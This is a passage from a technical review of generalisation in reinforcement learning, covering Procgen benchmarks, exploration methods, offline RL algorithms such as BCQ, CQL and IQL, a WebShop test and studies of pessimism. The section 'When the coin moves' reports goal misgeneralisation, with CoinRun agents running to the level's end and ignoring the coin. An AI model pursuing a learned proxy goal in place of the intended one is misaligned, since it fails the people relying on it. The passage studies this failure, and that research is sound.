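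Even then, the way a method chooses its training levels can distort its training score. Most of the outliers came from prioritised level replay, the only one of the seven methods that doesn't draw its training levels evenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it scored 2.6 in training and 27.9 on new levels.

### Two doors

Memorising levels is only part of the explanation. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent with few training levels also learns the wrong way to handle uncertainty. They imagine a robot zookeeper that can find the otters by reading a map of the zoo or by looking through the windows of the enclosures. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map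 more than 5% of the time, in which case looking through the windows would work better.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the training zoos don't settle how to read every new map. Many environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training. The new level is one of them and stays the same throughout the episode, but the agent can't tell which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic partially observed Markov decision process, "epistemic" because the agent lacks knowledge, not because something is outside its view. They prove that if the agent's initial beliefs about possible environments are correct, a policy's expected return in the new environment equals its average return over these possible environments, weighted by how probable each one is given the training levels.

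A smaller example shows how this affects a policy. Suppose each level has two doors and a sign showing which one leads out. The agent has memorized the signs in its training levels. On a new level, it gives one door a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If it opens the wrong door, it can try again, and the screen looks the same as before.

An agent that always takes the likelier door never gets out in 40% of new levels, because it repeats its mistake forever. An agent without memory can do better by choosing at random. If it picks the likelier door with probability p, it needs on average

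$$\frac{0.6}{p} + \frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

attempts. For problems of this kind, Ghosh and colleagues derive that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs. Here that gives

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{0.6}}{\sqrt{0.6}+\sqrt{0.4}} \approx 0.55$$

and about 1.98 attempts, hardly better than tossing a coin, which takes 2. An agent that remembers its last attempt can simply try the other door after a failure, and needs only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

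On the training levels, where the agent is certain, all three strategies open the right door on the first attempt, so training does not reward the agent for planning for a wrong first choice.

Ghosh and colleagues found this behaviour in an experiment with pictures of clothes. The agent had up to 20 guesses to name the item in a picture, choosing from ten labels, and lost a point for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, a Q-learning agent that got a new picture wrong kept giving the same wrong answer. Versions that guessed at random after the first mistake or ruled out labels they had already tried did better. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

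An action can also be right in most of the possible environments and still be a bad choice overall. If it earns 1 point in 99% of them and loses 100 in the rest, it loses 0.01 points on average.

This account may help explain why drawing actions at random worked so much better for Keshari's agents in the game miner. A little randomness can stop an agent from repeating a useless move. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because an agent should act randomly only where it is unsure.

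A training method called LEEP applies this idea. It trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. The researchers tested it on four Procgen games with a large generalisation gap. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in three of the games and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this.

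*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that LEEP often did far worse than PPO in other games, scoring 3.2 against 24.9 in StarPilot and 0.5 against 7.4 in BossFight. These results are evidence against LEEP's way of approximating the ideal policy, which Ghosh and colleagues themselves call crude, more than against the argument about uncertainty. The 2023 paper proposes instead that the agent explore during the test whenever it is unsure what to do. Adding this to PPO raised the score in StarPilot from 24.9 to 31.0 but lowered it in Plunder from 7.8 to 5.5. Adding it to the stronger IDAAC made little difference in most of the games.

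Ghosh and colleagues note that their theory also covers offline learning, since a fixed dataset can leave an agent just as unsure about its environment. During testing, an online agent has the same problem as an offline one.

### Exploring more than the training levels require

Before the test, an online agent can explore its training levels more than it needs to solve them, which an offline agent cannot do. Jiang and colleagues first tested the value of this extra exploration on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agents always started in one corner and had to reach another, but in the test they started in a different corner. The agents used Q-learning with a table of values, so the results did not depend on a neural network's ability to generalise.

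One agent explored by sometimes moving at random. The other picked the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Actions the agent has rarely tried get a large bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the usual corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route too, and the other often did not, even when it made 90% of its training moves at random.

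The agent could have walked to the new starting corner during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such test cases reachable and others unreachable. A level with a background colour that never appears in training is unreachable, because the agent cannot change the colour. In reachable cases, exploration helps almost by definition. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* proves that a policy that acts perfectly in every reachable state will also be perfect in every reachable test. It could do this by memorising the right action for each state.

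New Procgen levels are a harder case, since they are so varied that we can treat them all as unreachable. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) explain why exploration might still help. Their example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and four training levels, each with its own starting position and background colour. If the agent only ever walks straight to the goal, it can choose its direction from the colour alone, and it may learn to rely on the colour. If it also wanders into the other arms, it finds that the right move varies while the colour stays the same. It then has reason to ignore the colour, and is more likely to cope with a new colour.

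To test this, Weltevrede and colleagues made the agent take up to eight random steps at the start of each episode and trained it only on the steps that followed. An ordinary PPO agent did almost perfectly in training but often failed with a new background colour. The agent that started with random steps learned more slowly but did significantly better with the new colour.

The results on Procgen were mixed. Random steps don't lead far in these games, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a second agent to seek out unfamiliar states and let it play for up to 200 steps before the main agent took over. This made no significant difference on new levels in 11 of the 16 games, while scores looked somewhat better in three and somewhat worse in two. In the three games with better scores, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player stays still. Weltevrede and colleagues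 suspect that the second agent did not explore very well. It also used steps that would otherwise have gone into training.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with EDE. It keeps five sets of value estimates and gives a bonus to actions for which the estimates differ, since a difference suggests that the agent has more to learn about those actions. EDE builds on QR-DQN, a Q-learning method that explored by making random moves. On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times QR-DQN's, but EDE took about 2.4 times as long to run.

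But exploration also helps an agent master its training levels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain. The BigFish scores support this explanation. PPO scored 5.5 points lower on new levels than on training levels, and EDE scored 5.4 lower, so EDE did better on new levels because it had learned the training levels much better. In other games, such as Miner, EDE hardly learned to play. Rescaled as before, its scores on new levels average 0.34 over the 16 games, slightly above PPO's 0.31 and well below IDAAC's 0.50. IDAAC had the advantage of settings tuned for each game, whereas Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish.

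The early CoinRun experiments offer some further evidence that exploration helps. With 500 training levels, agents that acted more randomly during training did better on new levels, and the added randomness helped more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues tried, such as hiding parts of the image. However, the more random agents trained for twice as long as most of the others. Together, these results suggest that exploration may help agents play new levels, but unreliably, and much less than training on more levels does.

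### When the coin moves

In all these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Every CoinRun level, old or new, had its coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

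Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what earned the reward in training. If an agent instead dies or gets stuck, its skills have failed to carry over. Both failures produce low scores, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit a coin on the way, which inflates the test score. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Judging by the CoinRun table, training on 100,000 levels is more than enough for an agent to play new ordinary levels almost perfectly. It didn't help here, because running to the end and going for the coin earned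 the same reward in every training level.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could then find them anywhere. The argument about the two doors suggests another remedy. If the level didn't end at the far right, an agent that had kept both explanations of its reward would turn back for the coin.

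It is hard to know in advance what an agent has learned instead of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the policy had learned to move right. The value network that PPO trains alongside the policy gave its highest estimates to positions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. In a maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though its training gave it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

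Training on more levels is usually enough to prepare an agent for new levels from the same generator. If the new levels will break a regularity of training, the training levels have to vary the particular feature that will change, and testing on levels from the same generator won't reveal the problem if they don't. The amount of variation needed also differs between games. In another maze, where the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within increasingly large areas around that corner, and the agents kept relying on its usual location until the area was quite large.

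## Offline learners on new game levels and new shopping requests

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded online agents playing 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, trained six offline methods on the recordings, and tested them on 100 new levels. The online agents did best on the new levels. Behavioural cloning, which ignores the rewards, beat the offline reinforcement learning methods that use them, even when half of the recorded play was mediocre.

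### Handling actions that the recordings lack

Methods designed for offline learning try to stop the agent from choosing rarely recorded actions that it overestimates. In the earlier example, the data contain 995 moves up, worth 10, and 5 moves down, worth 4, but a network wrongly values moving down at 12.

Fujimoto and colleagues designed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a clone to imitate the recorded behaviour. The agent may take only actions whose probability under the clone is above a set fraction of the most likely action's probability. Mediratta and colleagues set that fraction at half. A good clone gives moving up a probability of 99.5% and moving down 0.5%, so the agent moves up, whatever value the Q-network gives to moving down.

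Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\, Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\right]$$

Here D is the dataset, y is the Q-learning target and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest action value the network estimates in that state, so the penalty is large when the estimate for some action is well above those for the recorded actions. In the example, the first bracket is 12.13 − 10.01 = 2.12. Training shrinks it by lowering the estimate for moving down and raising the estimate for moving up.

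Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. The usual target contains the highest value over all actions in the next state. IQL replaces it with V(s′), a second network's estimate of what a good recorded action is worth there, and trains that network by minimising

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\, u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

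where **1**(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. Mediratta and colleagues used 0.8, which makes setting V too low four times as costly as setting it too high. If a state's recordings contain equal numbers of moves worth 10 and 4, the average is 7, but V comes out at 8.8. A wild guess about a third move that nobody recorded does not enter the calculation. The final policy is a clone that gives more weight to recorded actions worth more than V.

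The Decision Transformer trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the player's next action without estimating values. The network's inputs are the recent screens and actions and the return that the player went on to collect. In the test, researchers enter a high return and the network outputs the actions it associates with that return. Mediratta and colleagues entered five times the highest return in the training recordings. They also trained the same kind of network without the returns, which makes it a behavioural clone with a short memory.

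These safeguards were designed for states like those in the data. The data has no recordings of a new level, so which actions count as supported there depends on how networks trained on the old levels respond to a new screen.

### Expert and mixed play on 200 levels

For each game, Mediratta and colleagues trained PPO agents online for 25 million steps on the easy setting. One finished agent then played the 200 training levels, and a million of its transitions became the expert dataset. A mixed dataset drew equally on this agent and an earlier version that scored half as much.

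The researchers used another 50 levels to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training. The stopping point mattered because many methods soon began to overfit. Like the Atari agents of Agarwal and colleagues, these offline learners therefore relied on some test play, which a real offline project might not allow.

The table shows average per-game scores, rescaled as before so that a blind agent gets 0 and near-perfect play gets 1. The recorded expert play averages 0.55 on this scale.

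| Method | Expert data, training levels | Expert data, new levels | Mixed data, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Cloning with a transformer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| BCQ | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CQL | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| IQL | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

On average, PPO beat all six methods on both training levels and new ones, but its lead over cloning may be modest. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, PPO agents that also trained on 200 levels averaged 0.52 on training levels and 0.31 on new ones. Cloning scored nearly as well on training levels and somewhat worse on new ones. These were different training runs, so the comparison is rough.

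Cloning's lead over offline reinforcement learning is larger. BCQ, CQL and IQL did barely better than a blind agent on new levels, even though rewards should, in principle, help a learner separate the good half of the mixed dataset from the mediocre half.

They were also well behind on the training levels, so much of their disadvantage was present before they were tested on new ones. Their generalisation gaps on expert data, between 0.20 and 0.25, are smaller than the clone's 0.27 only because their training scores were lower and had less room to fall.

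The transformers, by contrast, learned the training levels better than any of the three offline reinforcement learning methods but lost most of their advantage over the blind agent on new levels. In Miner, the Decision Transformer scored 11.42 on training levels, close to the clone's 12.36. On new levels, it scored 1.47 and the clone scored 7.85. Their training scores did not predict this gap.

### Where cloning lost, and where everything failed

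Offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning in four games, which the averages don't show: BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot. In each, at least one of BCQ, CQL and IQL beat cloning on new levels after training on expert data, and all three did after training on mixed data. The differences are sizable. In BossFight, CQL scored 7.91 with mixed data, while cloning scored 5.13.

In these four games, the player moves around a fairly open screen and earns points along the way. Many of the other games have mazes or platforms and award points only at the end, which gives Q-learning fewer rewards to learn from. This can't fully explain the results, because Chaser, Dodgeball and Plunder also award points along the way, and cloning led in all three.

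In Heist, all six methods scored below random play. Each level is worth 10 points if solved and 0 otherwise, so Keshari's average of 3.15 for random play means that it solved about 32% of new levels. The clone trained on expert data scored 2.42. BCQ, CQL and IQL scored between 0.44 and 0.58, so they solved about one level in twenty.

Keshari's online agents showed a similar pattern. In Heist, they scored 2.88 when they drew actions at random and 0.45 when they always took the most probable action. In Miner, they scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, and the three offline reinforcement learning methods scored between 0.43 and 0.80 with mixed data.

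BCQ and CQL normally take the action with the highest value, whereas a clone can draw its actions at random. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action can repeat a useless move forever, as in the example of the two doors. Some of cloning's lead in such games may therefore come from how the agents pick actions during the test rather than from what they learned. Testing the same trained networks under both rules would show how much of the lead comes from the rule for picking actions.

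### The usual ranking on a single level

Researchers developed these offline methods mostly by training and testing in the same environment, where offline reinforcement learning typically beats cloning when the data are of mixed quality. To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues repeated this comparison by training each method on recorded play from a single level and testing it on that level.

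With expert recordings of the first level chosen, the offline methods did about as well as PPO in most games, and many reached the maximum score. With mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games. On a second level, it matched or beat cloning in nine of the 16 games and was clearly better in BigFish, FruitBot, Heist and Jumper. These results roughly match the usual ranking, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation for the main result.

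However, this control both reduces the number of levels to learn from 200 to one and tests the agents on the level they trained on. Offline reinforcement learning was already behind on the 200 training levels, so the difficulty of learning many levels together must explain a good part of the reversal.

### When rewards should help

A theoretical analysis suggests why the usual ranking exists and why it need not hold on new levels. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares upper bounds on how much return each approach loses relative to the best policy. The bounds depend on how well the data match that policy. This is measured by C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a given state and how often the data contain that action in that state. If the best policy spends 2% of its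 time taking a certain action in a certain state, and this makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 2. For perfect demonstrations, C* is 1.

Let there be |S| states and N recorded transitions, let the effective length of an episode be H, and let the return never exceed 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

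With 100 states, H = 100 and a million transitions, perfect demonstrations give a bound of 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If C* is just 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More data would shrink every term except (C* − 1)H/2, because a clone copies the flaws in its demonstrations no matter how many it gets. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real clone may lose much less than 0.51.

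Kumar and colleagues expect offline reinforcement learning to outperform behavioral cloning on noisy data, provided the data cover what the best policy does. They also expect it to do better if the starting states change after the data are recorded, or if the exact action matters in only a few "critical" states. For example, a robot arm can approach an object along many paths but has to grip it correctly. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most of the paths are good enough, whereas behavioral cloning imitates the mixture of paths it was shown. On a path along a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, every state is critical and this advantage disappears.

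The idea might explain why cloning lost on four Procgen games, because several moves are often equally good on an open screen. This is only a guess, since measuring how many critical states each game has would take some work.

Kumar and colleagues' results favouring offline reinforcement learning over cloning apply to states that the data cover. They also prove that, with perfect demonstrations, no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case without an assumption about how the method generalises to unseen states. A new Procgen level consists of unseen states, so cloning's success there doesn't contradict their theory.

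Their experiments raise a more practical doubt about the Procgen ranking. They compared cloning with CQL, which Kumar had helped to develop, on expert data for 11 robot and maze tasks. Cloning beat untuned CQL in nine, but CQL led in eight after tuning. The tuning included measures against overfitting and underfitting and required no extra interaction. On one grasping task, cloning succeeded in 33.2% of attempts, while CQL succeeded in 22.8% before tuning and 51.9% after. With an equal amount of noisy data instead of expert data, CQL reached 92.4%.

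Mediratta and colleagues tuned their methods by trying, for example, several learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of CQL's penalty. But they chose one group of settings for all 16 games and kept the networks small, at about a million parameters. BCQ, CQL and IQL had trouble even with the training levels, so larger networks or more careful tuning might narrow cloning's lead.

### More levels or more recordings

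Mediratta and colleagues compared two ways to collect offline data: recording more play in the same environments and spreading the recording over more environments.

The researchers first kept the dataset at one million transitions and increased the number of levels in steps from 200 to 100,000. All six methods improved significantly on new levels. Their scores on the training levels hardly changed, so those scores did not reflect the improvement, as in the CoinRun experiments. The trend was similar when the researchers instead recorded ten episodes per level, so that the dataset grew as the number of levels increased from 200 to 1,000.

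In the next experiment, the number of training levels stayed at 200 while the expert dataset grew from one million transitions to five and ten million. Scores on training levels and new levels both rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed almost the same. Collecting ten times as much data helped less than keeping the dataset the same size and drawing it from more levels.

This advice is useful, but the first experiment doesn't show that the variety of levels alone caused the improvement, because a different agent recorded each dataset. The researchers trained a new PPO agent for each one, on the same number of levels as the dataset covered. The agent behind the 200-level dataset could memorise layouts, so some of its moves may make sense only to a player who knows what comes next. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has to react to what is on the screen. A clone that copies this agent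 will probably do better on new levels, even if it sees only a few of the agent's levels. If one agent had recorded all the datasets, the researchers could have separated the effect of the levels from the effect of the agent.

The largest datasets also probably include far fewer levels than the 100,000 on their labels. A million transitions spread over 100,000 levels would leave ten steps per level, which is shorter than most episodes.

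All the data added in the second experiment came from the same fully trained agent playing the same levels, and much of it must therefore have been nearly identical. Ten million transitions that included mistakes and recoveries might have helped more.

### Why the online agent did better

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that online agents have an advantage because they collect their own data and so meet a wider range of states. They suspect that offline reinforcement learning falls behind cloning because it avoids unfamiliar actions, which leaves it with poor choices on a new level, while a clone can act as the expert did in the most similar state it knows. They did not test these explanations directly. Weltevrede and colleagues have since examined this pessimism about unfamiliar actions and conclude that its structure matters more than its amount.

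A simpler explanation is that the online agent had far more experience. It trained on 25 million steps, while the main datasets hold one million transitions. Its experience was also more varied, ranging from its early mistakes to its play at the end of training. The expert dataset has few examples of what happens after a bad mistake.

Mediratta and colleagues could test this because they had kept the online agent's whole training log. They drew one, five and ten million transitions from it and trained the offline methods on those. All six methods had rescaled average scores close to or below zero, even on the training levels and with ten million transitions. In Atari, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues had trained successful offline agents on the same kind of log.

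The log should have helped if lack of varied experience were the main problem, but the failure is too broad to support a firm conclusion. The log runs up to the finished expert, so it must contain plenty of competent play, and cloning had worked well enough on the mixed dataset. It is strange, then, that a clone of the log played worse than an agent that cannot see the screen. The log's ten million transitions are also less than half of what the online agent learned from.

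The study shows that, with common methods and datasets of a practical size, online PPO agents play new levels better than agents trained on recordings of their play. We can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from acting itself, because the amount of data, its variety and the learning algorithm also differ. A tandem experiment like the one on Atari would keep these factors equal.

### New requests in an online shop

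Mediratta and colleagues also tested whether cloning keeps its lead in a more realistic setting, a simulated shopping site called WebShop with more than a million real products. The agent gets a request, such as an easy-to-use blue electric foot grinder for under $50, and has to pick a product from the search results, choose the right options and buy it. A partial match earns part of the reward. A separate language model wrote the search queries, so the agents learned only to choose products and options.

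A new Procgen level changes the layout but not what earns points, whereas a new WebShop request changes which purchase earns the reward on the same site. The WebShop agents trained on human demonstrations for 398 requests and then attempted 500 new ones. The researchers compared only behavioral cloning, BCQ and CQL, because the other methods would have needed major changes to handle long web pages and a varying list of possible actions.

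On training requests, BCQ bought a perfect match slightly more often than the clone, but the clone had the higher average score. Mediratta and colleagues think BCQ bought only when it was confident, while the clone also collected points for partial matches. On new requests, the clone had the highest average score and the highest rate of perfect matches. Its average scores on training and new requests were fairly close. With longer training, all three methods did much better on training requests, but their scores on new ones began to fall.

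The researchers then used an existing clone, trained on the human demonstrations, to generate datasets of up to 10,000 episodes. The larger datasets also covered more requests, so they were more varied. Performance rose significantly up to 500 episodes and changed little after that. More variety had helped in Procgen, but the clone that produced the data here made a perfect purchase for only 29.1% of new requests, and a copy of it would not normally do much better, however many requests it saw.

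The WebShop results support the finding that cloning carries over better than offline reinforcement learning. They can't be used to compare either method with online learning, because the study didn't test an online agent on WebShop. The new requests were also for the same kinds of products as the old ones, so they are a fairly mild test.

### Seven games with new recordings

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) later repeated part of the Procgen comparison, using its own recordings of 200 levels in seven of the games. Each dataset held a million transitions from expert, half-trained and random play. The researchers trained agents with the same six offline methods and added agents that learn in a world model.

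The world model predicts the next screen from the last four screens and actions, and a second network predicts the rewards. Both learn only from the recordings. The agent then starts from a recorded screen and plays an imagined episode of 5 to 22 steps, in which the world model generates each new screen. The simpler version picks starting screens at random. In the full version, half of the training reuses starting screens from which the agent recently did better than its value estimates predicted, on the theory that it has the most to learn there. The table gives the scores on new levels.

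| Game | Cloning | Best of BCQ, CQL and IQL | World model, random starts | World model, selected starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.35 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.98 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 2.21 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 0.50 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

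Cloning beat BCQ, CQL and IQL in all seven games, this time with data that included random play. However, Güzel and colleagues chose these games partly because offline methods had done badly in them before. All seven are among the 12 in which cloning had already led, so the experiment did not test the four exceptions. Mediratta and colleagues cite a similar result from NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout every time it is played. Cloning also won there, with a dataset of three billion transitions, which suggests that more data alone would not reverse the ranking.

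The world-model agents' results show that the recordings contain useful information that the other methods don't use. The short imagined episodes probably limit how much the policy can exploit the model's errors, a weakness Chen and colleagues found in such agents.

When imagined practice began from random starting points, the world-model agents averaged 4.03, hardly better than cloning at 3.91. Selecting the starting points raised the average to 4.99. Training each agent took about four days on a graphics card, and the study did not compare these agents with online agents. In Heist, even the best of them scored slightly less than random play did in Keshari's tests.

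## A simulated arm in unseen positions, and whether pessimism causes the failures

Mediratta and colleagues suspected that offline reinforcement learning did badly on new Procgen levels because it avoids unfamiliar actions. Other researchers have also blamed excessive pessimism for offline methods' weaknesses. Experiments with a simulated arm suggest that a very pessimistic agent can still cope with new environments if it is equally pessimistic about equivalent situations.

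### The case for less pessimism

Offline agents often need some pessimism when the data cover only part of what they can do, as *A Tutorial* (2025) explains. CQL's penalty is meant to produce a lower bound on the true values, but Levine and colleagues noted in 2020 that such penalties tend to push the estimates too low. The agent may then never choose the best action if it is missing from the data.

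Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed a milder rule, MCQ, in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the best recorded action in a state is worth 10, MCQ trains the estimates for unrecorded actions towards a value just below 10. That is low enough to keep the agent from choosing them, but avoids a steep drop in the estimates at the edge of the data, which can hamper learning. On 15 datasets from three simulated robots, where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MCQ averaged 79.2, IQL 68.9 and CQL 67.3. MCQ's lead over IQL came entirely from the 12 datasets that were not purely expert play. The online algorithm that MCQ builds on averaged only 9.0 when trained on the same data without any pessimism.

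IQL may also be too cautious, since it never evaluates an unrecorded action. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent consider actions close to the recorded ones, but give them only a limited weight λ in the target:

$$r + \gamma\left[\lambda \max_{a' \text{ near the data}} Q(s',a') + (1-\lambda)\max_{a' \text{ in the data}} Q(s',a')\right]$$

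If the estimates for nearby actions are right, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses only recorded actions. If they are wrong, the weight λ limits the resulting error. For example, if the estimate for a nearby action can exceed that for its recorded neighbour by at most 1, and γ = 0.9, bootstrapping can produce an overestimate of up to 9 when λ = 1, but only 2.25 when λ = 0.25.

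*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty altogether. In its simplest example, an agent chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays that machine, even if the other pays far more. Ni and colleagues instead train the agent on many reward models that give similar estimates for the recorded machine but different estimates for the other. The agent learns to try the unknown machine briefly and then stay with the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse but gains a lot if that machine is much better.

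The full method trains 100 world models and ends an imagined episode when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. On 12 robot datasets it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. Adding a mild penalty left the average almost unchanged at 80.4, and the strongest penalty cut it to 57.4. But the effect varied greatly between datasets, and on one that recorded mediocre performance by a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across a wider set of 33 datasets, the method was among the best on 5 of the 7 with mediocre performance and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre performance and narrow coverage.

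These results are good evidence that strong pessimism can hurt. But all the robot tests used the environment the data came from, so the results concern actions missing from the data. We can't tell from them whether pessimism also causes failures in new environments.

### An arm on a circle

Weltevrede and colleagues examined that question in *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), using a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The agent applies a turning force to each joint to bring the hand to a goal. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle around the goal, and its position is the context. The main tests use four training positions, 90 degrees apart, and 100 new positions at random angles.

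The arm always starts in the same pose relative to the goal, so rotating the whole scene by 30 degrees changes the network's inputs but not the forces that solve the task. A change that leaves the right answer the same is called a symmetry of the task, and a policy is invariant to it if the policy's output also stays the same. An agent invariant to every rotation will handle a new shoulder position as well as an old one. But the agent here trains on only four positions and has to learn from them that the angle is irrelevant.

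The task comes from *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025), in which new networks learned to copy a trained agent at two, four or eight evenly spaced positions. Their returns at the training positions were all between 1.16 and 1.17. At new positions, the returns were 0.39 for networks trained on two positions, 0.78 for four and 1.11 for eight. As in CoinRun, the training score did not predict how well an agent would do elsewhere.

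### Even and uneven pessimism

To study pessimism separately from the rest of offline learning, Weltevrede and colleagues list pessimistic action values and train a network to reproduce them. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. The level of pessimism, η (eta), is the largest amount by which any listed value is below the true one.

They prove two theorems about this set-up. Both assume an infinitely wide network, a task with an exact symmetry, and training on the states that a perfect policy visits in the training positions. The listed values must also give perfect play in those positions.

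One theorem covers pessimism that respects the symmetry, so equivalent states have the same listed values. If the best right action's listed value exceeds the best wrong action's by a large enough margin, the agent will, with high probability, also play perfectly in every new position. The required margin does not depend on η, so the result holds however large the pessimism is.

The published proof doesn't fully support that last claim. One step assumes that a pessimistic value is never further from zero than the true value, which is false when the pessimistic value is a large negative number. For example, −9 is lower than 1 but further from zero. Without this step, the required margin might grow with η.

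The other theorem states that, for some tasks, milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry will, again with high probability, do worse in new positions than much stronger pessimism that respects it. The milder pessimism must still exceed a certain threshold. The proof also relies on the doubtful step.

Uneven pessimism can easily arise from uneven recordings. In a simplified task based on the example in the proof, the agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three moves. Move A ends the episode and earns 1, and moves B and C do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every position. Suppose the recordings lack some moves at some positions, and the learner subtracts 1 from the value of each missing move.

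| Position | Missing from the recordings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | B | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | B and C | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | C | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (new), if the pattern continues | – | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

A has the highest value in all four training positions, so the agent plays perfectly there. But the values of B and C now change with the angle. Plotted against each other, the four pairs of values form the corners of a square, and each quarter turn moves to the next corner. A network that learns this as a smooth rotation will place the values for 45° on the circle through those corners, where C has a value of 1.11, so the agent chooses C forever and earns nothing. If the learner had instead subtracted 5 from both B and C everywhere, A would also have the highest value at 45°, by a wide margin.

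Weltevrede and colleagues tested both kinds of pessimism on the arm, using ordinary finite networks. The best possible return is about 1.

| Level of pessimism, η | Even: training positions | Even: new positions | Uneven: training positions | Uneven: new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

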